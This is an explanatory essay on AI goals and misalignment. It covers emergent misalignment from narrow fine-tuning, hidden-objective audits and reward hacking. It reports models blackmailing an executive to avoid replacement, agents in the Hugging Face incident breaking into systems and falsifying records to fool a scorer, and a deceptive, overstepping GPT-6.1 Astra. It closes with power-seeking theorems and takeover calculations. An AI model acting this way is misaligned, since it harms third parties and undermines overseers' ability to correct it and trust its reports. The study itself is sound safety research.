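Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models put more effort into work that would bring about outcomes they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven models and found them highly consistent. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Sometimes the model had ranked this outcome highly, such as saving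 lives in a country it favoured, and sometimes it had ranked it near the bottom. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

Work the models did for an outcome they preferred won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is within the margin of error of chance. The models could do better work, since telling them how important it was to perform well produced the better piece 77% of the time. Offering to fund something plainly harmful made their work worse.

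There are innocent explanations for this. A translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both, and a model may not believe the sponsor is real. But if a model greatly preferred Japanese lives to American ones as a final goal, we would expect it to try at least a little harder on their behalf. The forced-choice experiments are therefore only weak evidence that current models pursue strange final goals, and better evidence of which opinions training tends to produce.

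### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples that each paired a request for computer code with an answer containing a security flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes recommended crimes and praised dictators in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

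The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but presented the code as material for a course on computer security, and most of the broader change disappeared. Learning to write flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the code's apparent purpose mattered. The effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model changed in this way can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

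Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. The study counted the model as misaligned if it showed a wish to harm or control people or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. The researchers also produced the effect in o3-mini by rewarding it for wrong answers.

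Their explanation is that the model changes character. Suppose a model treats its training examples as clues about who is writing them. At first it assigns a 99% probability to the writer being a careful assistant, who writes flawed code 10% of the time, and 1% to the writer being a saboteur, who does so 90% of the time. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of a saboteur by nine, so after three the probability of a saboteur is 88%. The model then answers questions about money and politics as a saboteur would. In a security course, however, a good teacher would also write flawed code, so the examples wouldn't point to a saboteur. Gradient descent can have a similar effect without doing this calculation, because it strengthens whatever in the model makes the flawed code more likely.

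To look for such a character, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that respond to particular kinds of text. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the training. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment usually responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models less so. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the o3-mini models.

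Later work supports much of this explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models and traced them to web pages with stories about villains and domination. Nadaf looked for the character in a 14-billion-parameter model before any bad training. He gave the model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. From the difference in the model's internal activity, he derived a small set of directions that represent recklessness. When he blocked these directions throughout the fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions made no difference. When he strengthened the reckless directions in the original model, up to 45% of its answers were misaligned.

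Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. When Nadaf trained his model on the code from the original experiment, the version presented as teaching material led to at least as many misaligned answers as the version without that framing. This control worked well for GPT-4o but may not work for smaller models.

The change of character may not be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to represent different characters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues stress that the effect is uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others.

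### Values that move together

These experiments suggest that changing one of a language model's values through training can change others. For example, training a model to give dangerous advice about brakes can also change what it recommends to someone who needs money. This makes some combinations of goals harder to produce than others. A developer who wanted a model to sabotage code but be kind in every other way would have to keep the sabotage training from changing the rest of its character.

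Behavior that a language model learns in one role doesn't always carry over to its other roles. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models that learned to cheat for rewards while playing a character such as a "Competitor". The cheating stayed largely within that character. When the researchers first trained the character to respond more like the model's usual assistant, the cheating spread to the assistant too, and the gap in cheating between the two fell from 34.6 percentage points to 2. A model could therefore behave well as an assistant but have learned to behave quite differently in another role.

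A small amount of training can also reverse a model's whole set of traits. Six thousand examples, very few compared with the text a model first learns from, were enough to make GPT-4o recommend crimes. Wang and colleagues undid most of the damage with even less training. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misaligned answers, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

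A capable model can clearly have bad goals, at least if its answers reflect goals. But the motives this model expressed were those of a familiar kind of fictional villain, and nothing in these experiments resembles a machine that wants only paperclips. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that intelligence does not guarantee goodness than that an intelligent agent could want almost anything.

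### Installing a hidden objective

Developers can also give a model an odd objective on purpose. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to hold a hidden objective so that auditors could practise looking for it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues have since built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench* (2026) and trained them not to confess to them.

The researchers implanted some behaviours in the models by training on invented documents and others by training on demonstrations. They had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools. The agent found the behaviours more easily in the models trained on documents. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the behaviours harder to find.

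This is good evidence that designers can add a disposition nobody would expect in an ordinary assistant. It is also indirect evidence that the addition need not ruin the model, because a hidden objective that made a model noticeably worse at everything would be easier to detect. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result for misaligned models, some of which gave harmful answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent. But coherence is a low standard, since the strong orthogonality thesis would require a model with the odd goal to be just as good at long and difficult plans as a model without it.

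A hidden behaviour may also be only a habit rather than a sign of a goal. If a model always recommends one brand of insulin, its goal might be for the manufacturer to prosper, or it might just have learned to write the name. Auditors could test this by checking whether the model finds new ways to promote the brand when its usual way stops working.

The same methods can install goals that many people would welcome. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias decreased, and the new preferences carried over to questions it had not been trained on. Designers therefore have some control over a model's values.

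### From cheating to other misconduct

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that broader misconduct could also follow when a model learned to game its rewards (reward hacking). This finding matters more for ordinary development, because a model can learn to cheat without any developer intending it.

In a later test described in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misaligned behaviour rose clearly when models began to cheat, but not in models that never learned to cheat. The researchers prevented most of this rise by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Models trained this way still cheated, but otherwise behaved much like models that had never learned to. As in the security course, the effect of the same act depended on what it implied about the character performing it.

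The researchers also trained a model on documents that described cheating as compatible with good character. The model accepted this. It repeated the claim in debates and under hostile questioning, and spoke more favourably of its own cheating. But it still became misaligned when it learned to cheat. A model's apparently sincere beliefs about its conduct may have little influence on how training changes it.

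Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it became more likely to deceive and to sabotage human oversight. The test counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, which may explain part of the difference. The toxic persona feature had also become more active, so the test may have missed a change already under way.

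These results show that learning to cheat can make a model more likely to develop other bad goals, though they don't show that it always does.

### Whether more capable models have better values

If intelligence made agents moral, newer and more capable models should behave better. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compares four newer models with their predecessors from the same companies. The newer model scored better in 26 of 30 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 30 independent comparisons would be, because the results come from only four pairs of models, and a company that improves its training could improve several scores at once.

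*The Granularity Gap* (2026) finds no such progress in Google's Gemini models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scores on a test of graduate-level science rose from 62% to 92%, while the average sycophancy score barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.42. In the generation between them, the more capable Pro model was more sycophantic than the cheaper Flash model.

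As language models become more capable, their values may become more uniform without becoming better. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the most capable models have more concentrated and stable sets of values than smaller ones. But these values change between releases, so a company's latest model may not have the same priorities as the one it replaces.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in September that it would not. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at completing complex tasks and was less likely to stop before it had finished. But it was also more likely to continue without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more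 deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. A model that gives up at the first obstacle isn't very useful, but some obstacles are there for good reason. Training that rewards persistence could easily make a model worse at recognizing which ones it should respect.

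This is OpenAI's account of its own tests, without detailed figures, and the company still had to investigate the cause. It is a recent example of a model that became more capable without becoming more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that capability generally makes models less honest. OpenAI discovered the problem by testing the model, and would have missed it if it had assumed that a more intelligent model would behave better.

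### Whether emergent morality weakens the thesis

Most language models give decent advice, and in a study by Mazeika and colleagues, the more capable models were more opposed to coercive power. Nobody wrote these tendencies into a utility function. One could conclude that morality emerges with intelligence, and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore wrong or at least misleading.

These models differ in more than capability. The more capable ones have usually learned from more human writing, and their developers have often put more work into making them behave well. If the more capable models behave better, capability may not be the reason. To separate the causes, researchers would need to train models of different sizes on the same text, without rewarding any of them for good behaviour.

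Emergent misalignment comes closer to a fair test of whether knowing a great deal about the world is enough to make a model decent, because it changes a model's apparent values while leaving most of its knowledge in place. GPT-4o did not stay decent after it was trained to write insecure code, so its knowledge was not enough. The same thing happened with a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training, so the result doesn't depend on breaking down trained refusals.

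Measuring models' preferences cannot settle whether one goal is better justified than another, even when the models agree. Their agreement is not independent evidence of moral truth, because they were trained on much of the same text. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the models cluster on the left of American politics, and few people would take that as proof that the left is objectively right.

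Emergent morality weakens the claim that training is equally likely to produce any goal, and is a reason to expect fewer paperclip maximisers from current methods. It would count against the orthogonality thesis itself only if attempts to give models bad or strange goals kept failing, or kept making the models less intelligent. The damage to models' ability to represent characters might be an early sign of this, but so far researchers have found it easy to give models such goals.

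GPT-4o was easy to repair after it had been made misaligned, which offers some support for the idea that bad goals are unstable. When Wang and colleagues trained it on a mix of good and bad examples, it became misaligned only once at least a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. That is at least 1,500 bad examples out of 6,000, while about 120 good ones were enough to reverse the change. However, the good examples may have worked so quickly because they returned the model to a character that OpenAI had already spent a long time training. Researchers could test this by training a model as a villain from the start and counting how many good examples it takes to align it.

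## Why agents with different goals may seek the same means

People may be able to predict some of what an agent will do without knowing what it wants. A driver will probably want fuel, whatever the destination. Instrumental convergence is the similar idea that agents with very different final goals may seek the same means. If those means include things that people need, a machine could be dangerous whether its goal was to make paperclips or calculate the digits of pi.

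In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His list includes self-protection, self-improvement, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Bostrom's list is similar, but he thinks the word "drive" wrongly suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return whatever their goals in life, because not filing causes trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

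### Survival, thinking, technology and resources

An agent can usually do more for its goal if it still exists. A paperclip machine therefore has reason to protect itself even if it doesn't value its own survival, just as it has reason to protect its wire supply. But LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an exception in which two machines have the same goal and one is less capable. Suppose there is only enough electricity for one of two paperclip machines. If the older machine could make 1 million paperclips a year and the newer one 3 million, the older one should switch itself off.

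Better thinking helps an agent choose better plans, so Bostrom expects many agents to seek intelligence and information. They have less reason to if learning takes too much time or they can get good advice. Some goals require ignorance. A football fan who wants to enjoy a recorded match without knowing the score has reason to avoid the news.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that runs a hospital could both use cheaper energy. But an agent that wanted a rug woven by hand would have no use for a power loom. Bostrom points out that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good reason, since the looms threatened to make their skills worthless.

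Resources are useful because an agent with advanced enough technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet might gather resources from the rest of space, to defend the planet and to work out better uses for what was on it. This might take little effort, because a single probe able to copy itself could start the process. An agent would be an exception if its goal was to use as few resources as possible, and might be one if powerful rivals had already taken everything within reach.

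### Three claims about power

Survival, knowledge, technology and resources all give an agent more power to achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different final goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will therefore seek power.
3. They will seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

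The first claim doesn't establish the second, because an agent can have more than one goal. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The second claim doesn't establish the third either. Most people want some money and influence, but very few try to rule the world, and he thinks most wouldn't enjoy it.

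### One outcome or three

A simple calculation supports the first claim. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Behind the first is a single final outcome, such as being switched off for good. Behind the second are three other outcomes, and the agent can pick any of them once it has gone through. Nobody knows the agent's goals, so suppose its utilities for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The best one is therefore behind the second door with probability

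$$P\big(\max(U_2,U_3,U_4)>U_1\big)=\frac{3}{4}$$

If there were 99 outcomes behind the second door, the probability would be 99%. The agent chooses the second door because what it wants is more likely to be there, so it doesn't need to value having options.

But the result depends on how the agent's utilities are spread:

| Assumption | Chance that the agent chooses the second door |
|---|---|
| Four independent draws | 75% |
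| The agent cares equally about the three outcomes behind the second door | 50% |
| The first outcome's utility is the best of nine draws, and the others get one draw each | 25% |
| Four even draws between 0 and 1, but opening the second door costs 0.25 | About 50% |
| The same cost, but all utilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0% |

The third row could represent developers who train agents to accept being switched off but don't always succeed. In the last row, the agent cares so little about which outcome it gets that no choice of outcomes is worth what it would have to give up.

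### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad explains in a simplified form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, depending on a number γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state s as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*(s)-R(s)\big]$$

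Here V*(s) is the total reward from the best plan that starts in s, and the average is over the rewards the agent might have. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Suppose the agent stays forever in whichever outcome it picks, and rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A state that leads to only one outcome then has power 1/2, and one that leads to a choice of three has power 3/4.

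Turner and colleagues avoided assuming an even spread by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of swapping them between states. For example, there are 24 ways to assign four different utilities, such as 10, 6, 4 and 1, to the four outcomes behind the doors, and 18 of them put the highest utility behind the second door. More generally, if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, at least as many swaps make the first state more powerful than the second as make it less powerful. A second theorem shows that, under similar conditions, moving to the state with more options tends to be the best choice. An agent that is switched off can only stay off, so staying on is the better choice under most swaps.

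Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care about the far future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This behavior is closer to what people fear than a preference for staying switched on.

### Power without a fixed measure

Tarsney thinks such theorems assume too much about an agent's rewards and surroundings. In his 2025 analysis, he assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it prefers some outcomes to others, and that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. He doesn't assume that the outcomes' utilities are independent.

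Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. A mayor who can decide whether to build a park or a school has more power than one who must toss a coin, because the first mayor could also toss a coin. He proves that when one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would even take some risk to get it. More money or computing power might come close to extending an agent's options this way. So might survival, since an agent that stays alive can usually produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

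Few real choices are this simple, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one of them and leave the other three equally likely. A boost lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

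| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants the veto and the second wants the boost. To predict which an unknown agent will choose, people need to know whether similar agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

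The prediction is stronger for an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position could be better for its goal, whatever the goal is. Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent might still not try for it if the attempt was risky or its life was already good. Suppose getting exactly the world it wants has a utility of 1 for the agent, and trying and failing has a utility of 0. If living peacefully with people has a utility of 0.3, the agent will try only when its chance of success is above 30%, and if peace has a utility of 0.9, that threshold rises to 90%.

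Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to reveal less about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. He adds that one agent can sometimes have power without reducing another's. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would accept anyone's suggestion, each of them would have absolute power over the toppings. But agents that want different things and won't defer to each other can't all get their way.

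### Counting sheep

Thorstad raises three objections to the argument from Turner's theorems. The first is that the theorems mostly concern avoiding shutdown, which an agent can want for many reasons. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek a better position to do so. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer other agents to interact with.

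In his second objection, he imagines that engineers replace the single "off" state with a place called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move for ever between a huge number of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If there are enough of these states, the theorems imply that most swaps favour entering. Perhaps most agents would enter, which would give engineers an easy way to make them safe. But if a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states doesn't predict what it will choose.

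The Dreamland example is a good objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, but it doesn't show that real power is useless. The options a billion dollars gives an agent differ in ways most agents would care about, unlike a billion ways to count sheep.

The third objection, probably Thorstad's strongest, is that an agent acts on its own values, regardless of what most swapped versions of them would favour. Thorstad gives helping an old lady cross the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, most of the possible swaps favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, a well-trained agent might be very unlikely to have values that favour disempowering people.

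Other defenders of the third claim rely on misalignment instead of theorems. They argue that training will produce agents with goals people didn't intend, and that such agents will seek power over people. Thorstad replies that an agent can be misaligned without being a threat, for example if it cared a little too much about people drinking green tea. He also doubts that capable language models would follow an instruction regardless of the harm. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research into a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

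This exchange is weak evidence of what a model would do at work, because a model may know that an act is wrong and do it anyway.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave 16 language models control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industry. It then read that an executive who wanted to change the company's direction planned to replace the model that afternoon. It also read that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

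The researchers found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's was alone enough to make some models misbehave. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. A model with the goal of promoting American industry can't pursue it if the company replaces the model, and blackmail might prevent the replacement.

But the researchers designed the situation to give the model the means of blackmail and few other ways to protect its goal. Some models may also have noticed that the story was contrived. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. A model might also recognise a familiar kind of thriller and continue the plot. The percentages show that many models could behave this way under pressure, but they aren't estimates of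 how often an ordinary office assistant would.

Francesca Gomez later used the same scenario with ten models in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025). On average, they used blackmail in about 39% of runs. When they could report concerns through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1%. The channel would probably have made less difference if these models had been determined to survive or keep power no matter what.

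### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how many of them got around these restrictions and, without being told to, broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

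Early reports suggested that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's data for answers and "just completing a task". An outside investigation later found a stranger motive. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote while reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

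Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They quickly found a way to get the right answers without doing the tasks, but believed the scoring program would check how they had produced the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the effort gained them nothing.

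The incident can illustrate instrumental convergence even if the agents' goal was narrow, because the theory predicts that agents will seek access and information in pursuit of all kinds of goals, including passing a test. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents joined the attack to obtain shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI found that some had stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and sought access that might be useful to the group. This resembles a general pursuit of power more than ordinary cheating does.

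Another possible explanation is a habit learned in training. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded one of the models for probing the limits of its tools and looking for hidden files. An agent with this habit might gain access without working out what it was for. Researchers could try to tell the two explanations apart by giving agents easy tasks and checking whether they still seek access they don't need.

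Some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for the others, much as the older paperclip machine switches itself off so that the newer one can work. For a group of agents with similar goals, the survival of any one member may matter very little.

This incident makes Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o less reassuring. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then went back to looking for a solution. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

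The incident is good evidence for the second claim about power, at least for these models under these conditions, but much weaker evidence for the third. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they did try to falsify records of their actions to fool the scoring program. Neither investigation describes an attempt to take lasting control of anything people depend on. But the outside investigators focused on a single week and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, so they may have missed some motives.

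The agents would have had little reason to attack anyone, and might have sought much less access, if they could have satisfied their goals by reporting that a task was impossible. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked on it.

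## Which features of a goal bring an agent into conflict with people

Some forms of a goal are much easier for people to live with than others, even when the content is the same. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently wanted only to pass a test. The danger came more from the form of that goal than from its content, because the goal didn't rule out breaking into other people's computers.

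### What makes a goal incompatible

Whether a goal is compatible with human society depends partly on who has it. A toddler who wants every toy in the world is no threat to anyone. A goal is incompatible with coexistence for a particular agent in particular circumstances if the agent's best way of pursuing it would permanently deprive people of their lives, the resources they need or their say over their own affairs. A machine that blocks a road for an afternoon doesn't meet this definition.

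Some goals give an agent a direct reason to harm people. Armstrong compares his anti-agent, which exists only to thwart somebody else's plans, to a vengeful person. He imagines one that would keep ravaging a dead enemy's country because the enemy would have hated it. If an anti-agent targeted humanity, people would have nothing to offer it, since it would count any gain of theirs as a loss. But an anti-agent built to thwart somebody who wanted to destroy humanity would protect people.

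Many other goals don't concern people but require things that people need. A 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion illustrates this with a sewage pipeline in Washington, DC, which burst after concern for a rare bat helped delay repairs. Most readers were incredulous, because they needed the sewer and didn't care much about bats. The essay raises the concern that a very capable AI would see people the way those readers saw the bats, and might demolish Phoenix to build a solar farm. Such an AI wouldn't hate anyone in Phoenix, and it would build in empty desert if that were the best site.

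Some goals lead to conflict only when the agent is far stronger than people. Suppose a machine wants to bake as much bread as possible. While it is weak, it needs customers' money to buy wheat from farmers, and the police would stop it from stealing, so it behaves like an ordinary baker. If it later controlled enough robots to farm the whole country, it could make more bread by taking the land. Its goal would be the same, but nobody could have learned from watching the bakery that it would do this. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, similarly argues that the modest lives of people who seem unambitious don't show what they would do with the universe, because nobody has ever offered it to them.

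### Six features of a goal

The baking machine's goal could take many forms:

| Feature | Easier to live with | Harder to live with |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is satiable | Bake 500 loaves a day | Bake as many loaves as possible |
| How value grows with resources | A second wheat field matters much less than the first | Every extra field matters equally |
| How far ahead it looks | Today's bread | All the bread there will ever be |
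| What it concerns | Bread from this bakery | All the bread in the world |
| Limits on means | Buy flour and never steal it | Get flour in any way that works |
| Weight given to people | Bake less if baking more would hurt someone | Count only the loaves |

One of these features may be enough to prevent conflict. A machine that really would never take anything without the owner's consent could want unlimited resources and still not threaten anyone's property. But one feature can also cancel the protection another gives. The goal "bake 500 loaves a day for ever" is satiable on any given day, but because it has no end date, it could lead a machine to seize a million years' supply of fuel.

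### Gambling a tenth to win everything

The effect of the first two features is easiest to see in a gamble. Suppose an agent securely controls 10% of all resources. It can keep them, or it can try to take everything and end up with nothing if it fails. If u(x) is the value to the agent of having a share x, and having nothing is worth 0, it will gamble when its chance of success p satisfies

$$p > \frac{u(0.1)}{u(1)}$$

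| How value grows | Value of 10% | Value of everything | Gambles if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the square of resources | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| In proportion to resources | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| As the square root of resources | 0.32 | 1 | 32% |
| A share of 5% satisfies it fully | 1 | 1 | Never |

An agent is risk-averse in resources if it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble that yields the same amount on average. The square-root agent is risk-averse, and so is the satiable agent at these stakes.

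The satiable agent is peaceful because it already has enough. If it had only 1% of resources, and the value it placed on them rose steadily up to 5%, its 1% would be worth a fifth as much to it as 5%, so it would gamble at any chance of success above 20%. If anything less than 5% were useless to it, as half a bridge is, it would have nothing to lose and would gamble however small the chance. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues similarly find that the threat of running out of resources can make a rational agent either more cautious or more reckless (*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, 2025). A satiable goal therefore protects people only if the agent can get what it needs without fighting them.

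Real agents may also want several things, only some of them satiable. Yudkowsky expects training to produce a jumble of perhaps a hundred wants, and thinks that a little more energy would always help with at least one of them. Suppose 99% of an agent's value comes from wants that a 5% share of resources satisfies, and the other 1% grows in proportion to its share. Keeping a 10% share is then worth 0.99 + 0.001 = 0.991, so the agent will gamble on a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 99.1%. The insatiable want therefore has little effect while a takeover is risky. But if the agent becomes strong enough to be sure of winning, it will take over, because more resources would still help with that want.

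### Time, scope and limits on means

An agent that cares less about the future has less reason to make long-term plans for conquest. If a gain loses 10% of its value to the agent for every year of delay, a gain 50 years away is worth 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of what it would be worth today. Suppose the agent in the gamble values resources in proportion to their amount. If it could use its 10% now but would have to wait 50 years to benefit from a takeover, it would keep its 10% even if it were certain to win.

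An agent that cares only about its own task has no use for distant galaxies, though it might still interfere with anyone who threatened the task. Yudkowsky doubts that training will produce such agents by default. He argues that a utility function covering an agent's whole model of the world is simpler than one with an extra part that limits it in space, time and effort. This is plausible for a utility function that somebody writes down, but less clear for a trained model, because most training tasks are small and short. A model trained to fix programs, for example, may never have needed a preference about what happens elsewhere.

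He also makes the less technical argument that companies want AI systems to solve hard problems, and training for that rewards persistence. If OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. His example of persistence is OpenAI's o1, which was supposed to break into a piece of software during a security test in 2024. The software had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the test equipment, started the software, and made it output the answer.

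The incident is a good example of persistence, which is different from willingness to use any means. Employers want accountants who work hard and don't embezzle. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies also reject some models for pursuing goals too aggressively. But they can do this only if they notice the problem, and a company with less cautious competitors may be tempted to overlook it.

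The risk of conflict also depends on whether a limit applies to the agent's own acts or to the world as a whole. A machine working in a bakery will leave its neighbours' flour alone if it refuses to steal, but one that aims to minimize theft everywhere might lock everybody up to prevent it. The two could behave identically in the bakery for years, so their developers might not know which one they had made.

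### Earth's share of the sunlight

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence indifferent to people would lose something by sparing Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to keep Earth alive, and it could not collect that light. He is replying to the usual argument for expecting such a machine to leave people alone, which is that the solar system contains so much more matter and energy than Earth that the machine would have no reason to bother with Earth.

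Seen from the Sun, Earth covers a fraction of the sky equal to

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

where r is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. That is less than a two-billionth of the machine's income. Yudkowsky compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he will pay. He would need to want something that the $77 would buy, and a superintelligence indifferent to people wouldn't want anything that the gap would buy.

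One commenter objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is usually an easier request to grant. These criticisms are fair, but they depend on Arnault caring at least a little about other people. If a machine doesn't care at all, even a tiny saving is a reason to close the gap. Yudkowsky's argument still refutes the claim that the size of the solar system alone would protect people.

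In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares adds two reasons an indifferent machine might kill people sooner. It could burn living things for fuel to launch its space probes slightly earlier. People who have built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a rival, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to every human being would use far less than a trillionth of the machine's resources.

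### How little concern would be enough

Paul Christiano argues in a comment on Soares's post that a machine might spare people because of a very slight preference, since doing so would take so few of its resources. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honouring gods that many people doubt exist. Christiano thinks Soares should therefore have asked whether an AI would care about people very slightly or dislike them very slightly, since either preference would matter more than the resources.

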